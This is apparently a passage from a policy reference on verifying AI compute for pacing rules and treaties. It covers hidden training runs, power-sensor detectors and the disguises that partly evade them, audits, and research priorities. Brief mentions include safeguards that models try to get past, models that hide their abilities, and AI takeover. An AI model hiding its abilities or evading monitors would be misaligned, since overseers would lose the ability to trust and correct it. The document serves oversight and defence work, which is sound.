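As with any outside estimate of training compute, it is hard to know what fraction of their peak speed the chips could have reached. Suppose an operator with 10,000 H100s reports that its jobs ran at 35% of peak when good engineers could have run them at 45%. The operator could hide 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of work a month in that difference, enough to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within four months. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's best achievable efficiency as an open problem.

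Accounting therefore works better if the verifier can also examine the jobs themselves. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to do this without handing over a company's or a country's secrets:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data that enters and leaves the AI servers.
2. The verifier receives only a *commitment* to each record, such as a hash, which reveals nothing useful about the data.
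3. The operator stores the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks records at random, and the operator has to submit them to a secured evaluation environment.
5. Computers there run the same work again, compare the results and release only an answer in a form both sides have agreed, such as whether the work matched the declaration.

The design relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. A related post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues that the system doesn't have to stop every secret job, as long as evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

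### What 300 random checks can catch

Random checks work well because cheating on a useful scale leaves many illicit pieces of work to find. Suppose that 1% of the work in the operator's records is illicit, and that a check always recognises illicit work. The chance that 300 random checks all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching some of it. The same number of checks gives that chance whether the data centre is small or huge.

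A large operator can still do a lot with 1% of its computing power. On 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak, 1% of a year's computation is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier needs about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of catching 0.1%.

The calculation covers only declared work. If the operator leaves another building full of chips out of the records, no number of random checks will find it.

It can also be hard to tell whether a repeated calculation matches the original. Chips round their results after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Over billions of additions, these differences can change a word in a model's answer. Verifiers will therefore accuse honest operators if they demand an exact match, but tolerating differences leaves some room for cheating. Baker and colleagues outline ways to make repeated inference give identical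 results, which would let verifiers require an exact match without accusing honest operators.

### Proofs of inference and training

Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace much of this repeated work. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system based on a *zkSNARK*, which is a short proof that a calculation was done correctly and can be checked without access to the secret data behind it. A company first commits to a model's weights and can then prove that a particular answer came from them. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. Customers may also want them as evidence that a reseller hasn't substituted a cheaper model.

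*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-weight model from Meta, at 110 tokens a second on one H100. Older systems could take hundreds of seconds to prove one answer from a much smaller model. But proving an answer still takes much longer than producing it. Maverick uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token, so at an estimated two operations per weight used, an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could in principle process nearly 12,000 tokens a second. Proving an answer therefore takes roughly 100 times as much chip time as producing it, which is practical for random checks but not for every answer.

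A proof about an answer also doesn't show what the company's other chips were doing. For that, the verifier still needs compute accounting.

Proving how a company trained a model is harder, because training is a very long series of updates to the weights. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a chained record of these updates. Each update has to start where the previous one ended, with the same weights and the same *optimiser state*, the running figures that the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. This prevents a developer from secretly swapping in weights from another training run halfway through. The verifier checks the updates and rejects the run if it finds a false one, so a developer can cheat successfully only if the checks miss every false update.

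Such a record can show that a declared run followed the agreed procedure, but like a proof of inference, it can't rule out undeclared runs.

### Reading the power supply

Verifiers can use their own power sensors to distinguish training from inference without relying on the operator's records. The chips in a large training run usually work in step. About once a second, they finish a round of calculations and exchange results, and the power use of the whole data centre dips. Power use during inference is less regular because customers' requests arrive at different times.

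*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when its speed changes. The detector needs a power meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings and wrongly flagged 1% of inference workloads.

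The team then tested eight ways of disguising a run. Only one, which made the amount of work in each round vary enormously, often evaded the detector. Its strongest form hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, though a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of these runs. Longer monitoring would not have caught most of the rest. In a small experiment on real hardware, this disguise required 93% more compute to train an equally good model. A cheater using it would get only about half as much useful training from the same chips, so the sensor is valuable even when it misses a run.

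All the power readings came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that some legitimate work, such as running a model on a large batch of documents, has a similar power pattern. Batteries that smooth out a data centre's power use would hide the signal, and operators may install them just to protect the electricity grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

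### A baseline of permitted work

In April 2026, Ansari found no systematic tests of such methods against disguised training, but several appeared later that year. Most used a classifier trained on labelled examples of training and inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that two such classifiers were 97% and 98% accurate on ordinary work, but that their detection rate fell below 50% in the worst cases when tested on disguises absent from their training data.

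Kimpson instead built a detector that learns what permitted work looks like and treats everything else as suspicious. He clamped a sensor around a power cable of one H200, a newer version of the H100, and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The permitted work was inference (reading prompts and generating answers) and sitting idle. The detector learned from five-second windows of this work, without seeing any examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

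It also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated answers for less than half an hour, so the experiment provides little evidence about the false alarm rate in a busy data centre. If each of 10,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour.

The more worrying result concerns the baseline, which the verifier has to record on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That failure is obvious, and the verifier can fix it. But when he added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training run. It also raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have assumed that all was well.

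Inspectors therefore have to be present when the baseline is recorded, and they should regularly run some known training to see whether the monitor catches it. This test can mislead them if the training is undisguised, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training after the 18 windows were added. The test has to resemble the training that an operator might hide.

The method also requires the operator to declare every kind of work in advance. Kimpson used one small model with 168 million weights, whereas a cloud company runs thousands of programs for its customers. An alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which might be a harmless physics simulation. As with nuclear safeguards, an alarm justifies an investigation but does not prove a violation.

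### What a company uses its compute for

A pacing law might allow training but limit how much effort companies put into making AI more capable. IFP, a US think tank, proposes that if automated AI research passes a risk threshold, the government should encourage companies to move computing power from the risky work to uses such as serving customers and developing new applications. To check whether companies have done so, an outsider has to know what they use their chips for.

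*Verified compute allocation disclosures* would provide this information. In the version that Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose:

1. The company logs all the work its chips do, including who started it, how many chip-hours it took, and which models, code or data it used.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the work into categories, using both AI and human reviewers.
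3. It publishes the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In one illustration, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research. When it slows down, this falls to 20%, and the share used to serve customers rises to 51%. The company also describes to an auditor a random sample of about 30 projects that it classed as not capabilities research. If miscategorised projects used 10% of the compute in this group, the sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise the mistake.

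Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to understate their research. They argue that additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even then. That estimate comes from analysis, and no company has yet tested the full system. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 20% limit could actually be using 26%, nearly a third more than allowed. With a 10% limit, the same error would allow 60% more, so stricter limits need much more accurate audits.

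Deciding which work counts as capabilities research is harder than doing the arithmetic. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A tool that helps researchers find the cause of a model's mistakes may also help them train a better model. Under a broad definition, a pacing rule would restrict some of the safety research it was meant to allow time for, but a narrow definition would let a company relabel much of its ordinary work as safety research.

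Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that such a system should be built first, because nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips depends on it. Without it, a company could do the prohibited work on unmonitored computers. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute. To enforce Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, an auditor has to know that none of the company's computers are using the new model for research.

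Lifland also argues that delaying only large training runs would let better algorithms accumulate, so capabilities might jump when the delay ended. A limit on pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested, would have the same problem if it didn't restrict research. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers such a limit useful but less effective than other pacing rules, partly because developers could game the measure.

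### Finding undeclared data centres

All these methods assume that the verifier knows where the chips are. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres and groups them by the access they need. Satellites, electricity data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI companies need its consent, and chips that report their location or activity need rules for manufacturers.

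A secret training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,000 H100s to finish in 90 days, assuming they ran at 40% of their peak speed. With servers and cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A new building that housed them all would need a large grid connection or its own power station, and cooling equipment that satellites can often see. But an AI data centre's roof looks like an ordinary data centre's in satellite images, and a state could put the chips in an existing industrial site. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

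Chip supply is a better place to start, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips. If inspectors knew how many chips each factory made and where they went, they could look for the missing ones. Records of chips already in use are poor, as the wide range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate shows. The hidden project above would need only about 5% of the computing power in Epoch's central estimate. A treaty would therefore begin with an uncertain count of existing chips, and the count would become more reliable only as new, properly recorded chips replaced them.

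Insiders may be the best source on hidden projects, because a large one needs engineers, builders and suppliers. If 500 people know about a project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If the state cuts each person's chance to 0.1% by paying staff well and threatening their families, the overall chance falls to 39%. A secret project will also need fewer people as AI agents take over more of the work.

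A UN (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI lists whistleblower protection as one of four approaches, alongside audits, software and hardware. Countries could set up such protections now. Intelligence agencies already look for hidden military sites, but they often can't reveal how they got their information. A government that accuses a rival may have to choose between protecting its source and convincing other countries.

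### Training across distant sites

A developer could avoid building one conspicuous data centre by spreading the chips among many buildings. Across 30 sites, the 32,000 chips above would need only about 1.5 megawatts per building, which is much harder to notice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Its *Summary* of a longer report on verification warns that monitoring only the largest data centres would encourage developers to spread out their chips in this way.

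Large companies already train models across several sites. Google used more than one data centre to train its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023, and Microsoft has since connected data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on the same job. These sites are huge and have fast dedicated connections, so they would be hard to hide, but they show that distance alone doesn't prevent a frontier training run.

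Training over ordinary internet connections is much less advanced. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion weights in 2024. In March 2026, a group of volunteers and companies released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × weights × tokens gives an estimate of 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. A hidden network of this size would be far from the frontier, though better algorithms will make the same compute more useful each year. The more serious risk today is a state that connects a few dozen medium-sized sites with its own fibre.

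### Inference only, or training too?

People who want a verifiable slowdown disagree about which kind of work to verify first. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes two approaches. *Inference-only verification* is meant to show that monitored chips do nothing but run permitted models. *Training verification* allows training and checks that it stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

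Inference is easier to check than training because the weights don't change. A verifier can rerun a prompt on the approved model and see whether it gives the same answer. If a rule allowed only inference, inspectors also wouldn't have to decide which research improves capabilities. *AI 2040*, a plan for an international slowdown, recommends that this kind of agreement start with inference and add verified training later. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says that verification should be able to prove, for example, that a data centre is running inference and not training. Amodo is an engineering company that builds and tests verification equipment, including the sensor system that Kimpson used.

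But even inference-only verification has to be extremely good to slow training much. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes that at least one of three conditions would have to hold with today's algorithms:

- The verifier can account for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory.
- The operator wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a hidden training run can't build on its earlier progress.
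- Repeated calculations leave less than 0.01% of the outgoing data free to carry hidden information.

The post's author knew of no prototype that met any of these conditions. An early attempt by Amodo to wipe the memory of a rack of servers in a way that outsiders could verify reportedly took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

Lui supports work on inference verification but warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into it. An agreement that relied on it alone would have to ban all training on the monitored chips. Developers could not retrain a model to fix a dangerous flaw, and scientists could not train new models to study proteins or the weather. Governments may be less willing to sign such an agreement, or to keep to it for long. Training verification would make a more flexible agreement possible, but it is technically harder and may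 not be ready when governments want it.

The best order for this research depends on how soon governments might act. Inference-only verification is the more realistic goal if they want an agreement within a year or two. If they are preparing for a decade-long slowdown, research on verified training has to start before the inference-only system is finished.

The field is still small for either task. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers developing the technology. A workshop on the subject in May 2026 drew just over 100 researchers and engineers (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

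### Switching the data centres off

Verifying a complete halt would require much less technology. If a data centre is off, inspectors don't have to work out whether it is training a model or answering questions. They can read the electricity meter, seal the power equipment and install cameras, while satellites can detect heat from the cooling systems. MIRI says such inspections could begin almost immediately with existing technology, if countries let the inspectors in.

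*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) explains that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let them run again. Solving the remaining research problems would therefore make a pause cheaper, which could make governments more likely to agree to one.

A full shutdown would be enormously expensive now, since more than a billion people use AI and many businesses depend on it. A partial shutdown would cost less. If a country switched off 90% of its chips, inspectors still wouldn't know what the other 10% were doing, but the country could secretly do at most about a tenth as much training at its known sites. Neither kind of shutdown would reveal undeclared data centres, and a country could restart its chips within hours of expelling the inspectors.

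### Washington and Beijing

The most important agreement would be between the US and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) brings together Chinese and Western researchers to consider what past cooperation suggests about verifying AI commitments. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. They conclude that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. They also recommend that the two countries find ways to do verification research that both can trust. This matters because neither is likely to install monitoring equipment that the other designed alone.

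Arms control offers some encouraging precedents. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that the foreseeable challenges of verifying limits on AI could become no worse than those arms control managed successfully. But countries would first have to develop secure, affordable ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing secrets, and build an initial system they could quickly expand in a crisis.

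China was not a party to that treaty, and it has never accepted comparable American inspections of its nuclear weapons. A closer precedent comes from finance. In 2022, after refusing for more than a decade, China let American regulators inspect accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that audited companies listed in New York. It agreed because US law would otherwise have forced those companies off American stock exchanges. The case shows that Beijing can accept foreign inspectors when refusing would do economic harm, but audit files are much less sensitive than the data centres of a military or an intelligence agency.

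*When the World's at Stake*, an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, considers a more modest agreement than a halt. The US and China would each have to declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. Advance notice might appeal to both countries if they expected AI development to continue and neither thought a small lead would bring lasting dominance. If either believed a few months' lead could decide the contest, it would have a strong reason to hide a run, and even a small chance of success might seem worth the risk.

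Verification also can't make an unfair deal attractive. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and suggests that the US push for a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. A threat might get China to negotiate, as it did with the accounting firms, but it might also convince Beijing that the agreement is meant to hold China back. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the two countries' new official talks are vulnerable to such suspicions about access, verification and intent.

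### Verdicts by type of agreement

These ratings apply Ansari's maturity scale to the evidence above. All but the last row concern known data centres.

| Agreement | Cooperative company | Company that cheats | State that cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the share of compute spent on capabilities research | Near-term, with an agreed definition | Near-term for loose limits; needs research for strict ones | Needs research |
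| Declare large training runs in advance | Deployable | Near-term, with logs, audits and power meters | Needs research |
| Allow inference but no training | Near-term | Needs research | Needs research |
| Allow training within agreed limits | Near-term | Needs research | Needs research |
| Switch data centres off | Deployable | Deployable | Deployable only if the state lets inspectors in |
| Have no large undeclared data centres | Deployable, from the company's own records | Near-term, with chip sales and electricity records | Near-term for one large site; needs research for many small ones |

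## Which research would make the most policies workable?

An inspector checking a pacing agreement, a regulator checking a developer's compute report and an investigator tracing rented chips all need to know what a group of computers is doing. Research on that problem would help several policies at once, whereas a watermark that nobody could remove would help only one. The proposals depend on eight main technical problems:

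- *Upper bounds on ability*: showing that a model can't do something, however well people prompt or retrain it.
- *Safe dispositions*: evidence that a model will behave well in new situations.
- *Robust safeguards*: filters and monitors that still work when a user or a model tries to get past them.
- *Lasting removal*: keeping knowledge out of a model that people can fine-tune.
- *Lasting marks*: marks on AI-made content that survive deliberate removal.
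- *Trusted hardware*: AI chips whose reports and limits hold even against their owner.
- *Workload verification*: checking that known computers do only the declared work.
- *Undeclared computers*: finding the ones nobody reported.

In the table below, "Fails" means a proposal fails at its main purpose without a solution, "Better" means it partly works now and would work better with one, and a dash means it doesn't need one.

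| Proposal | Upper bounds | Safe dispositions | Robust safeguards | Lasting removal | Lasting marks | Trusted hardware | Workload verification | Undeclared computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Better | – | – | – | – | Better | Better | Better |
| Capability evaluations | Fails | Better | Better | – | – | Better | Better | – |
| Licensing of releases | Better | Fails | Fails | Better | – | – | Better | – |
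| Human oversight | – | Better | Fails | – | – | Better | – | – |
| Knowledge-removal rule for open weights | Fails | – | – | Fails | – | – | – | – |
| Marking of AI content | – | – | – | – | Fails | – | – | – |
| Chip tracking | – | – | – | – | – | Better | Better | Better |
| On-chip controls | – | – | – | – | – | Fails | Better | Better |
| Domestic pacing rule | Better | Better | Better | – | – | Better | Fails | Fails |
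| Treaty limiting training | Better | – | – | – | – | Better | Fails | Fails |

These marks are this reference's own judgements, and other people could reasonably fill in some cells differently.

### Counting and weighting

The simplest score gives a problem 2 points for each "Fails" and 1 for each "Better". Workload verification has two "Fails" and five "Better", so it scores 9. The next table also includes scores that weight the same cells in three other ways.

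When weighted by legal force, a proposal counts three times if it is in a law that already applies (thresholds, evaluations and marking), twice if the law exists but doesn't apply yet (human oversight), and once otherwise.

The severity weights come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks, saw each other's reasons and could revise their answers. The five risks they expected to do the most severe harm by 2030 were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (companies or states racing each other), weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. They put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. A proposal's weight is the number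 of these five risks it directly addresses, which is 3 for the pacing rule and the treaty, 1 for oversight, marking and chip tracking, and 2 for the rest.

The adjustment for time multiplies the simple score by 3 if a useful result against a company that cheats could plausibly arrive within about two years, by 2 if only a partial result could arrive in that time, and by 1 if it will probably take longer.

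| Technical problem | Simple score | Legal force | Severity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload verification | 9 | 13 | 21 | 27 |
| Upper bounds on ability | 8 | 14 | 18 | 16 |
| Trusted hardware | 8 | 13 | 16 | 8 |
| Undeclared computers | 7 | 9 | 17 | 14 |
| Robust safeguards | 6 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Safe dispositions | 5 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Lasting removal | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Lasting marks | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

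Workload verification ranks first in three columns and is one point behind first place in the fourth. Upper bounds on ability rank first or second in every column. Trusted hardware falls to fifth when the ranking accounts for time, because new chips take years to design and deploy.

The order at the top depends on how the table is counted. The pacing rule and the treaty have similar needs, and combining them into one row would leave workload verification, upper bounds and trusted hardware tied at 7. Counting only the "Fails" cells would leave workload verification, upper bounds, undeclared computers and robust safeguards tied. A safer conclusion is that lasting removal and lasting marks each matter mainly to one policy, while the others matter to several.

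### The cells most open to dispute

- *Capability evaluations and upper bounds.* Detecting an ability is enough for a law that only adds safeguards. Changing this cell to "Better" would put upper bounds behind both workload verification and trusted hardware on legal force.
- *Treaties and trusted hardware.* "Better" assumes that verification designs without trusted chips will work. If they don't, this cell should be "Fails", and trusted hardware would tie for first place on the simple score.
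- *Marking and lasting marks.* Labels on honest users' images already work. The cell is "Fails" only because the rules are also supposed to help people recognise deliberate fakes.
- *Licensing and safe dispositions.* A regulator might approve a hosted model because outside controls would contain it even if it behaved badly. That would put more weight on the safeguards.
- *Domestic pacing and undeclared computers.* A regulator that can demand a company's accounts and chip purchases may not need any new technique.

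### What others put first

The AI Futures Project argues that nearly all pacing rules depend on verified compute allocation, which fits the last two rows of the table. Lifland considers capability measurements desirable for all of those rules but essential for only some. He has "medium" confidence in these arguments, which cover only pacing. The other eight proposals can achieve something without workload verification.

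Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast AI self-improvement, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place. Even supporters of workload verification therefore see it mainly as a way to gain time, and researchers would need some of that time to work on the other problems.

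Ansari also mapped the 20 hardware mechanisms onto four settings and found that domestic regulation can work with the deployable ones, while the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Ansari's four priorities for investment are counting operations on the chip, proofs of training, sealed guarantee processors and licences built into hardware. This list ranks trusted hardware higher than the table does, partly because the study covers only hardware. The study's core treaty mechanisms also include physical inspections, which are deployable, and controls on chipmaking equipment, which are partly deployable. The gap between what treaties need and what is ready is therefore widest for treaties that allow training to continue within limits.

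Model researchers give a different answer. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate research areas from 1 to 5 on two scales. One was whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. The other was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a score out of 25:

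| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.6 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 |
| Security of weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
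| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |

The results support more work on capability tests and monitoring. They also suggest that hardware and security matter just as much but need larger, longer programmes. However, only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and as few as three rated some areas, including the top two. The survey mainly covered work on or around the model and closed in March 2025, well before the employees' letter drew attention to pacing. It is therefore weak evidence about the value of inspecting data centres.

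Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, would start with public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. Taylor set up the US government's centre for AI standards and now runs Axiomatic AI. Shared tools would make results from different companies easier to compare, but public tests are also easier to train for.

### Money, discoveries and limits

Some of these problems mostly need engineers and money. Companies already log much of what their chips do, and power meters and chip registers are ordinary technology. The UN brief on frontier AI lists the amount of compute and its allocation as verifiable today or in the near future. This seems right if the party being checked is a cooperative company, but optimistic if it is a state. Harack expects that compliance with rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments make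 a serious effort.

Other problems need a scientific advance. Without a theory of how models behave in unfamiliar situations, even ten times as many tests would not provide good evidence of safe dispositions. In a June 2026 interview with Reed, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Robust safeguards and lasting removal from open-weight models also need a scientific advance. Trusted hardware falls between the two groups, because the designs exist but nobody knows how much it would cost a state to defeat them.

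A few problems may have no complete solution, such as making a watermark that withstands every attacker or perfectly separating capabilities research from other research. A pacing rule would need that separation if it limited only capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say that the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact classification. They therefore lean towards counting harmless work as capabilities research, since the opposite mistake would let a company speed up unnoticed. They also note that a regulator could avoid the problem by counting everything an AI company does. That rule would be simple and hard to cheat, but it would restrict safety research too.

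Some policies can work around such limits. A pacing rule, for instance, can tolerate a blurred boundary if the cap leaves some margin.

### Milestones and funding

For *workload verification*, a useful milestone would be a trial at one large company where some staff try to hide capabilities research and auditors still keep their error below the 6% that Dean and Larsen think possible. Two companies have begun some of the groundwork. Amodo says it is building a pilot that records network traffic on a rack of H200 chips and repeats some of the calculations. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded attack team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Neither project's budget is public. Amodo says that developers of verification tools also need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some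 tools can verify only one kind of claim.

For *upper bounds on ability*, testers could publish a ceiling on a model's success rate at a narrow task, such as one kind of cyberattack. A second team with ten times the budget and permission to fine-tune the model would then try to exceed it. Ten ceilings in a row that held would be a real advance, although this would still happen about 5% of the time if 26% of such ceilings were wrong. METR, AISI and the AI companies all work on these tests. O'Brien and colleagues mention $25 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, for testing AI agents on realistic tasks, and a planned $40 million across 21 research areas, two of which concern models that hide their abilities or intentions.

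Independent testing also has running costs. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI paid for. An evaluator that relies on that much money from the company it is investigating is not fully independent. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028, but certification doesn't by itself fund their work.

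To find *undeclared computers*, inspectors could aim to match 95% of a year's production of advanced chips to known owners and sites. A government could also run a blind test by hiding a medium-sized cluster for analysts to find. Epoch AI and CSET study parts of this problem with public data. Intelligence agencies probably do much more, but their budgets and results are secret.

For *trusted hardware*, the milestone would be a manufactured chip or sealed enclosure that paid attackers can't open undetected after having it in their own laboratory for six months. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds some related work through its Scaling Trust programme, which has nearly £50 million and offers teams £100,000 to £3 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The programme mainly aims to let AI agents deal with one another securely, but the call for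 proposals from ARIA (2026) also covers new ways to establish trust in physical devices. A public test arena, which Amodo is helping to build, should open in early 2027, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*.

For *safe dispositions* and *robust safeguards*, researchers could predict how often a model will misbehave in situations that outsiders have written and kept secret, and compare the prediction with the result. The UK government says AISI's Alignment Project offers grants, computing power and mentoring from the institute's scientists. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that the first round covers eight countries and that OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million. The average grant is £450,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the full £27 million would pay for about a quarter of a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

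### If AI does some of the research

AI models could speed up several of these projects, especially where a computer can check the result. Another ARIA programme aims to use AI for *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program or chip design meets its specification. This could remove many software flaws from a verification device, but it would not protect the device from a physical attack that the specification left out, such as a sudden change in voltage.

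Other steps depend less on research. If AI halved the development time in the estimate Ansari cites, the wait for widespread governance hardware would fall from 5.5–8 years to 4.75–6 years. Factories, replacement cycles and negotiations would account for most of the remaining wait.

The same models will also help attackers find flaws in verification tools, and faster AI research means the capabilities these policies are meant to govern will arrive sooner. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Even if Erdil's estimate is right, governments should not rely entirely on hardware that will arrive in the 2030s. Methods that work with existing chips should be funded first, but hardware research has to start now if the hardware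 is to be ready at all.

### Is politics the real obstacle?

Many people would object that governments lack the will to act, not the tools. According to Fortune (2026), US policy was chaotic and changing rapidly when the employees wrote their letter requesting pacing tools. Ansari says better engineering can't resolve the objections to giving a few chip-producing states control over everyone else's computers. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree about how fast AI will advance, both think the US should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty.

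A lack of public concern is probably not the obstacle. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still oppose a treaty that restricts American companies.

The dependency table suggests that the answer differs between policies. Lawmakers have already adopted capability evaluations, human oversight and content marking, but each has at least one "Fails" rating in the table, so technical problems now limit what the laws can achieve. Chip tracking has no "Fails" rating, and the US could have required location checks earlier if Congress had agreed. Treaties face both technical and political obstacles. Better tools can reduce the political obstacle by making a treaty cheaper, as David (in Somerville) points out.

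In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with domestic rules and extending them to other countries later. This would reduce both obstacles, because the regulator would first deal with companies it can fine and search, not a rival state. Lifland and colleagues argue that domestic rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer advances to steal.

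New tools can also create political problems. Clark lists technical capabilities that would let governments intervene suddenly in the world's computing or slow the production of advanced chips. They include tracking important AI researchers and monitoring their computers. A government could easily turn these against critics or foreign competitors, so research on limiting what inspectors learn is part of making verification acceptable.

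### When research becomes an excuse

A company that opposes a rule can always try to delay it by asking for another study. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late. Ansari warns against passing laws that assume immature tools are ready, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. Ansari also warns against waiting for an ideal treaty before governing at all.

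Lawmakers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what happens if the research fails. IFP's pacing proposal already has an "if-then" form with preset risk thresholds. A law could add a deadline and a cruder rule that takes effect if no better method exists by then. For example, if auditors still can't separate capabilities research from other work, the cap could apply to all of a company's internal computing. Companies would then have a reason to help the research succeed, because they would face the cruder rule if it failed.
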